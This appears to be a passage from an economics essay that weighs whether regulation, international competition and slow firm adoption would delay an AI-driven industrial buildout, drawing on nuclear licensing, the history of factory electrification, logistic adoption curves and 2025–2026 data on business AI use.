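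Licensing the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about four years, from March 2008 to February 2012. The first of the two then took ten years to go from first concrete to commercial operation in 2023. The first Chinese reactor of the same design, at Sanmen, took more than nine years under a different regulator, so American rules can't be the main reason construction took so long. China now completes reactors of familiar designs in five to six years.

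In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That limit would have saved the Vogtle plant about two and a half of the fifteen years between application and operation. Rules also slow construction through inspections and design changes, so the total delay they cause is longer.

On this evidence, regulation made American nuclear power slower and more expensive to build, but weak demand and poor construction probably did as much to end the boom. An industrial buildout would have very strong demand, so it should be harder to stop. Shoreham is a more worrying precedent, because a local government stopped a finished plant by refusing to cooperate.

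### Would competition defeat restraint?

Binder expects regulation to slow a buildout but not to stop it. He argues that if one US state kept robots out, factories would go up in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States kept robots out and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would leave every other country free to build.

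If a country with 1% of world output allowed full automation and doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, it would overtake everyone else combined in about seven years. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, which is Binder's figure after accounting for consumption and construction lags, it would take about 16 years.

Companies already move to avoid restrictions. The turbines that power xAI's data centre near Memphis stand just across the state line in Mississippi. But competition between states gives companies a way around restrictions only if somewhere suitable stays open. Digital Realty expected another state to gain the business New York lost, but within three weeks the most obvious alternative had imposed its own pause.

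A small country would also struggle to grow so fast alone. Even if the United Arab Emirates covered its entire territory with the advanced solar panels that Binder proposes, they would supply less than a fifth of the energy the world uses now. The country could import fuel or build reactors, but it would still need machine tools, chips and magnets from abroad.

This gives the main suppliers a lot of influence. If the United States, China and a few allies agreed to withhold ASML's lithography machines, Chinese magnets and similar essentials, they could probably hold back a small country for years. The other suppliers could not hold back China this way, because it already makes most of what robot factories need. Agreement between Washington and Beijing therefore matters more than agreement among the other 190 or so governments. It would be hard to reach because each would fear that the other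 was cheating, though large factories and power plants are easy to see from satellites.

Trade barriers seem to be a weaker constraint. Other countries could refuse to buy the permissive country's goods, which would at first make it harder for that country to pay for imported machines. Lost exports would matter much less later, because a fast-growing automated economy mostly makes machines and buildings for its own use.

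Public opposition shared across countries might slow the buildout more than any treaty. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China stopped approving new reactors for a time, and it still hasn't allowed any inland. So authoritarian governments may also hold back when they fear an accident or unrest, though they can generally ignore local objections more easily than democracies can. A Forethought podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill raises the possibility that authoritarian countries could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one.

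In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" (which they define as a 10–33% probability) that regulation will block growth above 30% a year. They think AI will resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because its economic and military advantages are so large that governments will want it despite the dangers. They also point to Britain, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and people out of the country for decades, and Britain had given up the bans by the 1840s.

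Both comparisons support the case for fast growth less than they seem to. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years, so the incentive to acquire them has not overcome every obstacle. Britain was trying to keep a technology that its rivals wanted, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen where most voters don't want the technology. Much of the review's case also rests on AI becoming cheaper to train, and so harder to police, but a copper smelter or robot factory can't be hidden the way AI training might be.

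Their estimate still seems reasonable for their question of whether rules could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. Holding growth there would probably require lasting restraint by both the United States and China. A delay of several years in some democracies is much more likely and would mainly affect where a buildout began.

### What faster approval would give up

Reviews and permits exist because a project's owners don't bear all the harm it causes. A mine can poison a river that a town drinks from, and a data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills. Tom's Hardware's *70% of Americans oppose data centers near their homes* reports that Maryland complained to federal regulators about a $2 billion bill for grid upgrades that would serve data centres in other states. A public review gives people a chance to object while the plans can still change.

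Some reforms would speed up permitting while keeping most of the protection that review provides. Agencies could hire more staff, share data and review each standard design only once. They could also use AI to search old studies and check new ones. A hard deadline is riskier, because an agency that runs out of time may approve a project it hasn't understood, or reject it to be safe. Skipping the review, as Germany did for its gas terminals, means finding out about any damage afterwards.

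Fast growth would make such mistakes more expensive. If the economy doubled every year and the number of plants with a flawed design grew with it, a fault that took five years to appear would by then be in 32 times as many plants. Studying the first plants carefully and then approving copies quickly would delay a buildout by perhaps a year or two without slowing every later round. Neighbours would still have a say over each new site only if the law gave them one, and the more weight it gave their views, the more of the slowdown would remain.

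## How slowly firms adopt new technology

Even where the law allows automated factories, companies must decide to build them and learn to run them. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology first working and coming into wide use, which has lasted decades for some important technologies.

New technology usually spreads in four steps. Someone invents it, a first firm puts it to use, most other firms adopt it, and firms then reorganise their work around it. The largest gains have often come from the reorganisation, so the share of firms using a technology can be a poor measure of how much it has changed production.

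### The adoption curve

Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped logistic curve. Few firms adopt at first because few have seen the technology work. Adoption speeds up as they watch competitors use it, and slows again when only the reluctant are left. The share of firms that have adopted by year t is

s = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which half of them have adopted and k is the rate constant. The formula rearranges into

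ln(s/(1 − s)) = k × (t − m)

The left side is −2.2 when s is 10% and 2.2 when s is 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k years.

Electric motors in American factories are a good example. They supplied slightly under 5% of the power that drove machinery in 1900, according to David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, and about 78% in 1929, according to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*. The left side of the equation therefore rose from −2.94 to 1.27 in 29 years, which gives

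k = 4.21 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.145

and 4.4 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 30 years to go from 10% to 90%. The curve puts the halfway point in 1920. That is close to the record, since electricity's share was just over half in 1919.

The S-curve of adoption is less reliable for predicting how much a technology will matter. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that technologies do not follow the curve when the data include how intensively each adopter uses them.

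### How factories electrified

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. Devine describes how the entire network turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a room or the whole plant. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

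Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. For years, most put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines. Finally, they moved to "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine.

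Unit drive let managers place machines in the order that materials moved through the plant, and rearrange one department without stopping the others. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

David argues that the delay came largely from old plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. New plants also needed architects and engineers who understood the new layouts. David says they gained this experience by working out the details in many kinds of factory and many places, in a passage quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023). David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that power from utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914–17.

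Devine's figures for US manufacturing show how late the gains came (1879 = 100).

| Year | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 72% in the 1920s, compared with 28% over the previous twenty years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose by 52%. Electrification doesn't explain all of this. An unsigned online summary of David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, attributes about half of the acceleration in productivity to electric motors. David and Wright also emphasise that mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer.

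The change in capital matters most for an industrial buildout. By 1929, factories needed about a third less capital than in 1919 to produce the same output. In the one-industry economy described earlier, a reduction of that size would raise the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.99 a year. Reorganisation could therefore make growth much faster, but factories reorganised around electricity about forty years after the first motors.

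### Lags between countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, finds that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Developing economies still use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

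These lags affect who would benefit from a buildout more than when it could start, because one large country would be enough to start it. If output there doubled every year, a country that began 15 years later would be 15 doublings behind, unless it could import the machines and skip the early stages.

### Why productivity can fall first

Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes ten of them off production to redesign its processes and train the others. Its output falls by about 10%. The ten are creating something valuable, but national statistics mostly don't count it as investment, so the firm appears less productive. Once the new processes are in use, output rises without any recorded investment, and the firm appears more productive than it is.

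In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern a J-curve, after the shape of measured productivity over time. They estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computers and software had been counted.

The early fall in productivity when firms adopt a new technology is mainly a problem of measurement, but adoption can also disrupt production. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys covering tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses in 2017 and 2021. Factories that used more AI were at first less productive, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use. They held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. For plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether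 they had people with AI skills, the estimated productivity loss was about 44%, although McElheran and colleagues don't consider that typical.

Plants that survived the initial loss after adopting AI did better later. Among younger plants, an extra standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Older plants accounted for much of the initial loss, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked. The results are preliminary and concern the AI of several years ago. They also exclude plants that closed, so they may overstate the later gains.

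### What American firms are doing now

The best current data on firms' AI use come from the Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of US businesses every two weeks. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The newer figures therefore can't be compared directly with the older ones.

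On the new question, adoption rose from about 18% of firms in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). On a logistic curve, that increase implies a growth rate (k) of about 0.38 per year, so adoption would take about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% and would reach 90% in 2035. The estimate is very sensitive to the July figure. If that figure were one percentage point higher, the 12 years would become nine and a half, and if it were one point lower, they would become 15. The readings also varied between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

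The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at those firms, because large firms are more likely to adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 said they used generative AI for work (Allen 2026). Some of them presumably work for employers that haven't adopted it.

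In the Census study, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption rates don't reflect how much a firm uses AI, so a company that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs a factory with AI.

Larger companies are adopting AI faster, but with little effect on profits so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

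Software development is a useful test, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Those numbers would fit together if writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster:

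1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

Developers still have to decide what to build, test it and get others to approve it. They may eventually reorganise so that AI does more of this work, as owners did when they removed the line shafts from their factories.

### Industrial robots

Firms have adopted industrial robots slowly, even though the technology has worked for more than half a century. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2023, up from 74 in 2016. South Korea had 1,012 and the United States 295. South Korea makes a lot of electronics and cars, which robots are well suited to making, but American manufacturers can buy the same machines and have been much slower to do so.

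*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, implies that robots run by AI would spread slowly too. Binder gives a reason they might spread faster. Earlier robot arms could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. If AI could direct a robot without this programming, the main cost of installing one would fall sharply. The slow spread of robots so far is therefore weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt much more capable ones.

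### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly AI methods improve. They think each of four steps has its own speed limit: inventing new methods, turning them into products, deciding to use those products, and changing firms, laws and habits in response.

Safety is one limit on how quickly firms adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Users have reason to be cautious. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It partly relied on doctors having already recognised the illness, because one of its inputs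 was whether they had prescribed antibiotics.

Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. An AI system can learn chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, because developers could expand each round only as far as was safe.

The other limit Narayanan and Kapoor identify is organisational. Much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it from documents, and what it learns at one firm may not apply at another. People also take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

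Better AI models don't refute this argument, because it concerns what happens after a model is built. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that many readers had become more sympathetic to their thesis after one disappointing model. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts their points about reliability and slow diffusion but argues that they understate AI's effects.

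The evidence for slow adoption seems strongest for work that can hurt people, such as medicine and driving, and weaker for factories. A robot's mistake in a factory without human workers usually ruins some material or damages a machine. The owner can decide whether faster learning is worth those losses, and can run a hundred trial production lines at once. Chemical plants, power stations and building sites near homes would still need much more care.

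### Could firms hire AI like a worker?

Binder replies that generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. By one measure, 40% of US adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% used personal computers within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology. Their objection is especially relevant to an industrial buildout, because firms have to buy and install robots.

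His stronger argument is that sufficiently capable AI would spread like a new supply of skilled workers. A firm can hire an engineer without redesigning itself, because the engineer asks questions, learns the unwritten rules and becomes useful within months. An AI system that could do the same would overcome much of the organisational limit by itself, and once it had learned how a plant worked, the owner could copy it for every shift.

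This would make the first stage of adoption much faster, but it would resemble putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been. The robots would work in buildings, at machines and on schedules designed for people. Binder's main estimate, in which output doubles about every year, requires only this first stage, because it keeps the production methods of 2017. His faster range, in which output doubles every four to eight months, depends partly on producers redesigning those methods.

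The history of electrification is stronger evidence against the faster range than against the main estimate. AI could shorten factory redesign by planning layouts and applying what it learned at one plant to all the others. Factories once needed a generation of engineers to gain experience, but AI systems might not need as long.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to be able to replace workers this completely in the period they discuss. Much of their disagreement with Binder is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and only partly about how fast firms would use it.

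### New firms and what they would need

Investors who don't want to wait for old firms to change can start new ones, which have no older equipment, such as a working steam plant, to protect. According to the summary of David's paper, the best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco, metal products and transport equipment, while other industries waited for old buildings to wear out. In McElheran and colleagues' data, younger firms have also coped better with industrial AI.

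Fast growth would make old plants matter less. If 5% of capital wears out each year, about two-thirds of the capital in an economy growing by 3% a year is more than five years old, compared with only about 2.5% in an economy that doubles every year. Even if no existing factory ever changed its methods, nearly all production would soon come from newer factories.

That calculation applies only once growth is under way. At the start, existing owners hold most of what a newcomer needs.

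| What newcomers need | Who has it now | How newcomers could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Many private owners and governments | Buy or lease it, usually with a choice of sites |
| Plants and grid connections | Existing manufacturers and utilities | Buy whole companies or sites, or build and wait |
| Permits | Current operators, usually for one site and use | Buy the site, or apply for new ones |
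| Machines and materials | Suppliers with long order books | Outbid other customers, then make their own |
| Customers | Firms with contracts and a record of reliability | Pass buyers' tests, or sell to other newcomers |

A newcomer that buys an old firm gets its land, grid connection and customers at once, along with a building designed for the old methods. If a plant earns its owner $10 million a year and a newcomer expects to earn $30 million from it, both can gain from a sale. But some owners can't or won't sell. State companies control much of the world's oil, for example, and a local electricity network is usually a legal monopoly.

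Customers' slowness to rely on new suppliers should be the easiest problem to avoid. A carmaker may test a new supplier's parts for a year or more before relying on them. But a fast-growing automated economy would mostly make machines and buildings, so new firms could sell many of these to one another.

Suppliers that are slow to automate would be harder to avoid. Suppose newcomers begin by buying 1% of a supplier's output and double their purchases every year, while the supplier expands by 20% a year with human workers. The newcomers' share rises by two-thirds each year, so after nine years they are buying everything the supplier makes. Their own growth would then fall to 20% a year, unless they used less of the product or learned to make it themselves. They would reach this limit much sooner with machine tools, because the fastest-growing mix of industries devotes about 16 times as large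 a share of its output to machinery as today's economy does. If newcomers started with 16% of a toolmaker's output, they would be buying all of it in less than four years.

Newcomers could probably start making ordinary machine tools within four years, but at today's pace they couldn't open a new copper mine in that time, and they might not learn to make lithography mirrors. Binder's claim that slow adoption only postpones an industrial explosion therefore holds for industries that newcomers can enter. Where an existing owner controls something newcomers can't buy, copy or do without, that owner's slow adoption would lower the growth rate for as long as the control lasted.

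The length of the delay is largely guesswork. New firms would need a year or two to build their first plants and probably another year or two to get them working well, so three or four years seems reasonable in industries they can enter. If the buildout had to wait for old manufacturers to reorganise, a decade or more would be more plausible.
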